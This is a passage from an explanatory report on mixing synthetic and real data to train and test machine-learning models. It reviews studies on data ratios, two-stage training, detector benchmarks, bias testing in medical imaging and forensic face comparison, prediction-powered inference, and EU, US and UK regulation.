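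In experiments that pool real and synthetic data, error often falls and then rises as more synthetic data is added. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on 100 real brain scans plus varying amounts of synthetic data. Error was lowest with about twice as much synthetic data as real. When they made the synthetic scans noisier, departing from the best ratio raised error more. Their generator was trained on other patients' scans from the same large collection, so it drew on information beyond the network's 100 real scans.

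Shidani and colleagues also derived a formula for the best ratio of synthetic to real examples. By this formula, the best number of synthetic examples grows more slowly than the number of real ones, so a developer who collects ten times as much real data should use only about six times as much synthetic data. But the result is sensitive to how the developer scales the images. The formula gave a ratio of 1.96 with the original pixel values, close to the best ratio in the experiment, and 0.12 with standardised values. Shidani and colleagues suggest using between one and two synthetic examples per real one.

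The best ratio of synthetic to real data varies between tasks. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026) trained a network to count the branches of canola plants, using 400 real photographs and images from a plant growth simulator. With real photographs alone, the count was off by 1.069 branches on average. Adding seven synthetic images per real one reduced the error the most, to 0.988, and ratios from 5 to 22 all helped. Beyond 22, the network did worse than with real photographs alone. For rephrased web text, the best synthetic share was about 30%, or less than one synthetic token for every two real ones.

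Synthetic data can also replace some of the real data. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) kept the training set for a bubble detector at 2,240 images and varied the synthetic share. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 25% synthetic images, which cost about two cents each, but it was clearly worse when all the images were synthetic.

Weighting means multiplying each synthetic example's contribution to the training loss by a chosen factor. Jain and colleagues tested it with real data from a second source in place of synthetic data. In one test, they trained a model to classify film reviews from IMDb and added reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. With a well-chosen weight, the combination beat either source alone, and adding more Rotten Tomatoes reviews always helped, whereas adding more without weighting could make the model worse. They found good weights by trying several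 and measuring the error on held-out real data. They also give a formula that predicts the error of a mixture from models trained on each source separately, so developers have fewer mixtures to try.

In the regression setting that Dohmatob and colleagues studied, the best weight for the synthetic data was close to zero, so the developer might as well discard them. The formula for the average also gives a weight near zero when real data are plentiful.

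### Why real data should usually come last

In two-stage training, the real data can correct what the model learned from the synthetic data. Suppose a model is learning a single number, and each example moves its estimate 1% of the way towards that example's value. Training on synthetic data leaves the estimate off by *b*. Each real example then removes 1% of the remaining error on average, so after 500 real examples less than 1% of the synthetic error is left. If 30% of the examples are synthetic throughout training, the estimate instead settles around a value that is off by 0.3*b*, however long the model trains.

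Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proved a similar result for models with many features. Mixing always leaves some error, the "strong model collapse" that Dohmatob and colleagues described. Two-stage training avoids it because the synthetic data only determine where the second stage starts. In the example with a single number, the first stage helps if it moves the model closer to the right answer.

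The real data can correct an error only if they contain enough relevant examples. In the linear model, the weight on a feature that hardly varies in the real data changes very little in the second stage, so whatever the model learned about that feature from synthetic data remains, including any mistakes. A large neural network may behave less predictably, and a long second stage could make it forget rare cases that only the synthetic data contained.

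Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Image Useful for Transfer Learning?*, tested the order on ten image classification tasks and called the two-stage method "bridged transfer". They started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 images per category. The table shows accuracy on four of the tasks and the average over all ten.

| Training data | Aircraft | Cars | Food | Dogs | Average of ten |
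|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images per category | 66 | 42 | 750 | 100 | – |
| Real only | 79.7% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 70.7% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| Synthetic, then real | 83.9% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Same, with a new final layer and Mixup | 85.2% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Two-stage training beat mixing on all ten tasks, but it beat real images alone on only five. The researchers traced the problem to the network's final layer, which turns features into categories. Training on synthetic images had improved the features, but the final layer seemed to have learned to associate the generator's artifacts with particular categories. They replaced this layer with a randomly initialized one before the second stage and added Mixup to the first stage. With both changes, two-stage training beat real images alone on every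 task.

Some of that advantage may come from Mixup, since the comparison does not include a network trained on real images with Mixup. The poor results for mixing may be due as much to the weight of the synthetic images as to the order of training. Synthetic images of aircraft outnumbered real ones by 15 to 1, and mixing lowered accuracy by nine points. For food, where the numbers were much closer, it lowered accuracy by less than one point. A weighted mixture might have done better, but the researchers did not report one. With two-stage training, accuracy was still rising at 3,000 synthetic images per category, the most they tried, perhaps because the synthetic images could not outweigh the real ones in the second stage.

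Training on real data last also worked better in the RoentGen-v2 study of chest X-rays and the July 2026 study of CT slices. In other cases the advantage was small or the order reversed. *Curriculum-Based Strategies for Efficient Cross-Domain Action Recognition* (2026) combined synthetic aerial videos with real videos filmed from the ground. Training two networks on the merged data gave accuracies of 59% and 71%, and two-stage training did about the same or slightly better.

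*From Synthetic Databases to Relational Representations* (2026) trained models on real and synthetic databases of linked tables. Training in stages beat mixing the same data in all three comparisons, and the best model for classification trained on real databases first and synthetic ones second. Real data usually belong in the last stage because they resemble the cases the model will be used on, but they may not have had that advantage here, since the model was tested on kinds of database that were not in the real training data.

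### Detecting pallets, fruit and hands

Several recent studies trained object detectors on both real and synthetic images. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) trained a detector to find warehouse pallets. They had 160 real training photographs and three sets of 500 renders, which ranged from realistic to deliberately random. They trained each version of the detector ten times and measured its average precision, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely a predicted box must match the true one.

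Bay and colleagues' pallet detector, trained on only 16 real photographs, scored 0.643 on familiar pallets and 0.466 on pallets with unusual colours and positions. Detectors trained only on renders did poorly on familiar pallets, and the best of them beat only the detector trained on 16 photographs. Adding renders to real photographs helped most when there were only 16 photographs. Training in two stages usually worked better than mixing renders and photographs. Partly realistic renders helped most with familiar pallets, and random ones helped most with unusual pallets. But each test set had only 20 photographs, and Bay and colleagues say some gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

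*Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (Hutter-Mironovova, 2026) used two larger test sets of 100 photographs each. The real training photographs and one test set showed plastic fruit against the same background, while the other test set showed real fruit against a new background. Scores are average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Training images | Plastic fruit, same background | Real fruit, new background |
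|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 0.978 | 0.748 |
| 50 real, 1,000 synthetic | 0.974 | 0.747 |
| 50 real, 5,000 synthetic | 0.975 | 0.737 |
| 100 real | 0.983 | 0.703 |
| 100 real, 1,000 synthetic | 0.983 | 0.743 |
| 100 real, 5,000 synthetic | 0.984 | 0.680 |
| 1,000 synthetic | 0.626 | 0.565 |
| 5,000 synthetic | 0.656 | 0.510 |

Hutter-Mironovova concludes that combining real and synthetic data reduces the need for hand-labelled photographs and makes the detector more robust. The scores do not support this well. Fifty real photographs did as well without synthetic images as with them, so the synthetic images saved no labelling. The best result on real fruit also came from 50 real photographs alone. On plastic fruit, the detector already scored almost as high as possible with real photographs alone. Adding 1,000 synthetic images to 100 real ones raised the score on real fruit by 0.04, but adding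 5,000 lowered it. Each setting has only one score, so either change could be due to chance. The paper describes the combined training as mixing the data in one passage and as two stages in another, so it can't be used to tell which works better.

Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, had much more real data, with 6,507 photographs of workers' hands at a saw. They used an image generator to add gloves, jewellery or tattoos to the hands while leaving the rest of each photograph nearly unchanged, so the original labels still applied. They trained a detector on the real and generated images together, then on the real photographs alone at a tenth of the learning rate. It tended to do better than a detector trained only on real photographs, including on gloved hands. Both detectors used ordinary augmentation, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. But the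 two-stage detector could train for 245 passes through its data, compared with 75 for the real-only detector, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

### Choosing which synthetic examples to use

Developers can often generate far more synthetic examples than training needs, so they can choose how many to keep for each label. In the canola study, Darvishpour and colleagues used 18,000 synthetic images, or 45 per real one, and varied how many showed each number of branches. Using equal numbers for every branch count gave an average error of 1.70 branches, much worse than the 1.069 from real photographs alone. Matching the proportions in the real data reduced the error to 0.942. Smoothing those proportions slightly, so that rare counts appeared more often, gave the lowest error, 0.912.

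The label proportions therefore mattered more than the ratio in this task, and strict equality was harmful. The researchers calculated the real proportions from all their photographs, including the test set, which may have made the results look slightly better than they should. Good proportions could not compensate for too much synthetic data. With 36,000 images, even the best proportions they tried gave an error of 1.211.

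Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, studied which synthetic examples to keep within each label. Their main theorem covers linear regression on a mix of real and synthetic examples with many features. In this setting, the error on real data depends on the covariance of the synthetic features (how much each varies and which vary together) but not on their averages. For a given total amount of variation, the error is lowest when the synthetic features vary in the same pattern as the real ones. When features outnumber examples, they proved this only for real features that are uncorrelated and equally variable.

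Bias in the average was the whole problem in the first example, but it doesn't matter here because a regression learns a relationship. A sample of unusually tall people gives a poor estimate of average height, but it can still show how weight depends on height if the heights vary enough. The theorem also requires some real training data; with synthetic data alone, the averages do matter.

To apply the theorem, Rezaei and colleagues describe each image by its CLIP features. Their algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the synthetic image that brings the set's covariance closest to that of the real images. They compared this with other ways of selecting images, including DS3, which groups the synthetic images into clusters and keeps the clusters nearest to real images. For CIFAR-10, they used 200 real and 800 selected synthetic images per category. These are the accuracies for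 classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, and for a pretrained network on microscope images of cells:

| Added images | CIFAR-10, GAN | CIFAR-10, text-to-image | ImageNet-100, GAN | ImageNet-100, text-to-image | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 86.8% |
| Random synthetic | 49.4% | 51.3% | 54.1% | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| Synthetic, closest to the real average | 50.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
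| Synthetic, DS3 | 52.8% | 54.2% | 57.5% | 53.5% | 89.7% |
| Synthetic, matched covariance | 54.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 53.1% | 90.0% |
| More real images | 61.1% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 62.7% | – |

Matching the covariance always beat random selection, but its lead over DS3 was mostly within the variation between runs. It worked best on CIFAR-10 with GAN images, where the researchers had deliberately limited the generators' variety. Choosing the images closest to the real average, which favours typical ones, helped much less there. Using more real images worked better than any selection of synthetic ones wherever the researchers tried this.

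The theorem assumes that synthetic labels follow the same rule as real ones and that only the inputs differ, while Li and Zou assume that only the labeling rule differs. Most generators get both the inputs and the labels somewhat wrong. Matching the covariance will not detect mislabeled examples, such as a picture of a cat labeled "dog", and, like a fitted generator, it tends to copy any gaps in the real sample.

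### A practical procedure

No ratio or training order works everywhere, so a developer has to compare several options on real data. The evidence supports the following steps:

1. **Set aside real data for validation and testing before building the generator.** If the generator learns from these examples, the comparison will favour synthetic data.
2. **Train a baseline on real data alone, then another with ordinary augmentation.** Cropping, rotation and Mixup cost little and have often matched the gains from synthetic images. Agarwal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*, recount a study in which pasting objects into photographs at random did worse than ordinary augmentation, though pasting them in sensible places helped.
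3. **Check whether more real data would help.** Train on half of the real data and then on all of it. If the second model is barely better, the real sample is probably not what limits accuracy, and more synthetic examples of the same kind are unlikely to help much.
4. **Match the synthetic labels roughly to the target proportions, with somewhat more of the rare ones.** Remove examples with wrong labels, then select for variety.
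5. **Try two-stage training and a few mixtures.** Start with one or two synthetic examples per real one, then try a higher ratio and a lower weight. For two-stage training, use a smaller learning rate in the real stage, and try replacing the final layer before it.
6. **Give every option the same ordinary augmentation and number of training steps, and run each several times.** Keep the synthetic data only if they beat the better baseline on real validation data by more than the variation between runs. Check the results for rare cases and small groups separately.
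7. **Compare the gain with what the same money would buy in real data.** In the fruit study, 50 labelled photographs were worth far more than 5,000 renders.

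## Testing models with synthetic data and with real data

Developers often turn to synthetic data because they have few real cases from the target distribution. But they need real cases to test the resulting models and compare training methods, so the same shortage makes it hard to tell whether the synthetic data helped. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency.

### How many real cases a test needs

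Kulynych and colleagues describe a hospital that adds synthetic patients to its small training set. The model improves in tests on the hospital's own patients, so a second hospital with a different population starts using it. The improvement may disappear or reverse there, and nobody can find out without labelled records from the second hospital. The same problem affects any other method of making up for groups missing from the training data.

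The problem is often solvable because testing needs far fewer cases than training. Kulynych and colleagues describe a developer who has hundreds of target cases, enough for a test, but would need thousands for training. Training sets thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, while a test may estimate only one, such as the share *p* of cases the model gets right. With *m* test cases, the standard error of that estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). For a model that is right 90% of the time, 400 cases give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

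When two models are tested on the same 400 cases, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the model trained with synthetic data corrects 30 of the baseline's mistakes and makes 12 new ones. Its accuracy is 4.5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.6, so the gain is probably real. If it corrects 14 mistakes and makes 10 new ones, the gain is 1 point with a standard error of 1.2, which could easily be chance.

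A few hundred cases are not enough to test small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 of its members. If a model is right for 90% of them, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 6.7 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues say that a developer with no target cases at all cannot reliably tell whether synthetic data helped or did harm, and should collect at least a small representative test set before anyone uses the model.

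### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

The standard way to check synthetic training data is to train one model on synthetic data and another on real data, then test both on real cases that were not used to train either model or the generator. Guitart (2026), in *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients*, recommends deciding in advance how large a difference in performance is acceptable. In the study of diabetes patients in Andalusia, the model trained on synthetic records did slightly worse than the one trained on real records. Whether such a difference matters depends on what the model is for.

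This check suits synthetic data meant to reproduce a real dataset. Guitart, who works for an AI company and favours wider use of synthetic patients, points out that the check cannot validate data meant to fill a gap in that dataset. If the source data contain no patients with a certain condition, real cases held back from the same source won't contain any either. The developer then has to look for an independent real dataset, or ask doctors whether the synthetic patients are plausible and document the assumptions behind them.

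*Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* (Baschet, Marque and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes copying existing records from simulating cases that nobody has observed. A generator can be good at one and bad at the other. The paper also recommends that researchers report results for each demographic group, because a good average can hide a failure in a small group.

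Testing a model on synthetic data from the generator that produced its training data is much weaker than testing it on real data, because the test set shares the training set's errors. Suppose a generator gives chest pain to every synthetic patient with a heart attack, although some real patients have none. A model that looks only for chest pain will detect every synthetic heart attack but miss those real patients. Generating more test cases would make the misleading score look more certain. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was an extreme case. It recognised nearly all new pictures from the same generator but few photographs. Testing on data from a different generator may reveal some errors, but not those that both generators make.

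### What synthetic tests can add

Two real photographs rarely differ in only one way. If a face recognition system makes more mistakes on older people, the cause could be their age, their glasses or the quality of their photographs. With rendering software, a developer can change one attribute and keep the face, pose and lighting the same, so any difference in the system's output comes from that attribute. Text-to-image models give developers less control, since a model asked for an older face may also add glasses.

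Synthetic tests can also include as many members of a small group as the developer wants. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), Boris van Breugel, Nabeel Seedat and colleagues proposed generating test records for small groups and for populations that differ from the available test data. They reported that the synthetic records gave more accurate estimates of a model's performance on minority groups than the few real test cases alone.

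This can work without outside information because a generator fitted to data from all groups can apply patterns from larger groups to smaller ones, such as the way blood pressure rises with age. The results will be misleading if the small group differs from the others in a way that its few real records don't show.

### Face comparison as evidence

Forensic laboratories can express the strength of a face match as a likelihood ratio:

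LR = P(score | same person) / P(score | different people).

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that two images of the same person would be 1,000 times as likely to produce a given similarity score as images of two different people. To convert scores into ratios, a laboratory fits a calibration to pairs of images whose identities it knows. If a system gives unusually high scores to different people from one group, a calibration fitted to the whole population will overstate the evidence against members of that group.

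Few collections of real CCTV images include enough people from each group to measure demographic bias. For *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) instead generated 4,991 synthetic people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, gender and age. They appeared in passport photos, everyday scenes, degraded CCTV stills and simulated video. Geradts tested eight face recognition systems, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use. For each type of image, Geradts set the threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people would match.

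The groups hardly differed on passport photos. On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, while European faces had almost none. Compared with the average group, a single calibration overstated likelihood ratios by a factor of about 2 for Indonesian faces and understated them by a factor of about 2.6 for Northern European faces.

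Some of this difference could have come from the generator. Geradts had to remove 70% of one image generator's candidate West African faces as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of its Northern European faces. Groups whose synthetic faces were more alike also had more false matches. Geradts therefore repeated part of the test with a second generator, using the same 1,008 descriptions of people. The error in the likelihood ratio differed between the most extreme groups by a factor of 5 to 9 with the first generator, depending on the recognition system, and by a factor of 2 to 3 with the second.

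Geradts also tested six of the systems on real faces from BFW and RFW. The table gives each group's false match rate and its likelihood ratio error relative to the average group. An error above 1 means that a single calibration overstates the evidence.

| Group | False match rate, BFW | Likelihood ratio error, BFW | False match rate, RFW | Likelihood ratio error, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 2.4 | 1.14 | 1.3 |
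| Asian | 1.41 | 1.4 | 1.07 | 0.8 |
| Black | 0.72 | 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.3 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.8 |

Geradts concludes that synthetic faces reliably show the direction of the bias but not its size. The table supports this for Indian and White faces, but less clearly for Asian and Black faces. Likelihood ratios for Asian faces were overstated on BFW and understated on RFW. Black faces had fewer false matches than average on BFW, although Afro-Caribbean faces had been among the worst affected in the synthetic test. Both real collections consist of celebrity photographs from the web, so they can't show how large the bias is on real CCTV.

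Synthetic faces were also useful for calibration. Geradts fitted a calibration to synthetic CCTV stills and, after normalising the scores, applied it to real surveillance images of 130 people. Its error on a standard measure was 0.020, close to the 0.018 from a calibration fitted to the real images. But when the scores were normalised differently, 4% to 7% of pairs showing different people were treated as evidence that they were the same person. Geradts chose the successful combination after comparing several, so it still needs to be tested on other real images.

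Software settings can also distort such tests. The commercial system's default setting rejected 22% of the images, mostly CCTV and video images with small faces, where the bias was largest. A laboratory that kept the default would have unknowingly excluded many of the hardest cases from its results. Geradts recommends that any synthetic test include a second generator and at least one set of real faces.

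### Finding the worst-served patients

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose two-stage training improved a COVID-19 classifier for the worst-served group, also used their generator to test for bias. They wanted to know which patient groups, defined by sex and age, got the worst results from five classifiers trained on real CT slices. The reference was a real test set of 71,037 slices from 746 patients. They compared it with a smaller real test set of 16,761 slices from 187 patients and with synthetic test sets as large as the reference.

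Only seven of the ten groups could be ranked by Matthews correlation coefficient. The synthetic slices gave the same order as the large real set, a rank correlation of 1, while the small real set had a rank correlation of 0.61. The next table shows how far, on average, each test's coefficient was from the reference.

| Size of the group in the small real test set | Error of the small real test | Error of the synthetic test |
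|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 slices | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Synthetic slices gave better estimates for groups with fewer than 1,500 real slices and worse ones for larger groups. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest using a synthetic test to identify groups that need attention, then measuring the problem with synthetic or real data, whichever is more accurate for a group of that size. They warn that the 1,500-slice threshold applies only to their generator.

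The comparison favours the synthetic test, though. The generator had learned from about 72% of the real slices that the researchers later divided into the large and small test sets. The synthetic slices could therefore reflect many of the patients in the reference set. A hospital with only the small test set would not have those training slices, and if it did, it could test on them directly. A fairer experiment would train the generator on patients who appear in neither test set.

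The synthetic slices may also have represented the age groups poorly. A separate classifier identified the requested age band in only 37% of them, compared with 20% expected by chance, but the classifier itself may have been bad at recognising age.

### Correcting an automatic judge

Sometimes there are many real cases but few correct labels. A company might have its model's answers to 10,000 real questions but only enough money for experts to check a few hundred. It can ask another AI model to judge all the answers. Kulynych and colleagues note that such machine-made labels are a form of synthetic data. If the company treats them as real labels, its estimate of the model's accuracy will be precise but may be wrong.

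Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to correct the judge's average:

1. The automatic judge marks 80% of the 10,000 answers as correct.
2. Experts check another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same population, and find that 75% are correct.
3. The judge marks 82% of those 200 as correct, so it is 7 points too generous.
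4. Subtracting 7 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 73%.

The result is lower than the experts' 75% because the judge's scores suggest that the 200 answers were slightly better than average.

The uncertainty in the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Suppose the judge accepted 20 wrong answers and rejected 6 right ones among the 200 that the experts labeled. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the experts' labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 290 expert labels. The judge's uncorrected 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, which makes it look far more reliable than it is.

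The correction is valid only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones, or if the company knows how the two differ and adjusts for it. If experts check only short answers because these are quicker to read, they will measure the judge's error only on short answers. The expert labels must also be correct, and nobody should have used the 200 cases to train or adjust the judge.

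The method helps little when the judge is inaccurate. In this example, once the judge and the experts disagree on more than about 19% of cases, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone. A later version, called PPI++, uses the data to estimate how much weight to give the judge, so an inaccurate judge has little influence. Small groups remain a problem. If a group makes up 5% of the population, only about 10 of the 200 expert labels concern its members, which is too few to measure how the judge's errors differ for that group.

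Kulynych and colleagues also point out that the guarantees cover only certain quantities, such as averages and the results of some regressions. Most of these methods apply to real cases with machine-made labels. Research on how to get valid estimates from entirely synthetic cases has only recently begun.

Some researchers have proposed adding synthetic patients to clinical trials that recruit too few real ones. If a generator fitted to 100 patients produces 300 more, the usual formula for 400 patients halves the standard error even though nobody has observed a new patient. A test set cannot show whether the estimated treatment effect has improved, because the true effect is unknown. Another team predicted treatment outcomes for real patients and used prediction-powered inference to correct the predictions. This improved the trial's ability to detect an effect while keeping its conclusions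 valid.

### What regulators accept

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that recognise faces at a distance. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. An amending law from July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left these requirements in place. Article 10 doesn't prohibit synthetic data or limit its share, so synthetic datasets have to meet the same standard as real ones.

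The amendment also moved the rules on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a applies them to more developers and users of AI systems. They may use sensitive data only if they cannot detect and correct bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", and they must record why. Geradts's results could support an argument for using real faces, since tests with synthetic faces revealed a bias but couldn't establish its size.

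The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. According to the leasing trade body Leaseurope, the amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no specific standard for accepting synthetic patients as evidence. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is non-binding. Baschet and colleagues report that the FDA does not yet treat groups of synthetic patients as a distinct kind of evidence in its guidance on medical AI. They add that, as of 2025, regulators in general still required researchers to use real data to confirm findings from synthetic data.

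Guitart reports that the FDA's medical device centre has proposed a scorecard for synthetic medical data. Its criteria include how closely the data match the real distribution, how much of the real variety they cover and whether their quality is consistent across demographic groups. The scorecard helps developers describe their data's quality but doesn't define when synthetic patients are acceptable as clinical evidence. Guitart also cites a finding that no drug or medical device has yet been approved on primary evidence that was mainly synthetic.

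Experts convened by the United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, have gone into more detail, though not in official guidance. In *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), which covers tables of patient data, they say that evidence should not usually be purely synthetic without "a very strong justification", and that manufacturers should generally rely less on synthetic data for riskier devices.

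Reich and colleagues consider unseen real-world data the gold standard for testing a device before sale, but they think regulators may accept a synthetic test set if the manufacturer can justify it. The manufacturer should be able to explain how the test set is independent of the training data and how the generator differs from the model under test. These explanations address the risk that the training and test sets share the same errors.

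They also put accuracy ahead of privacy when generating the data. They recommend restricting access to the synthetic records instead of adding noise, which is most damaging to small groups. If uncertainty remains when the device goes on sale, they suggest the manufacturer collect real-world results over the five years before recertification and compare them with the performance it estimated from synthetic data.
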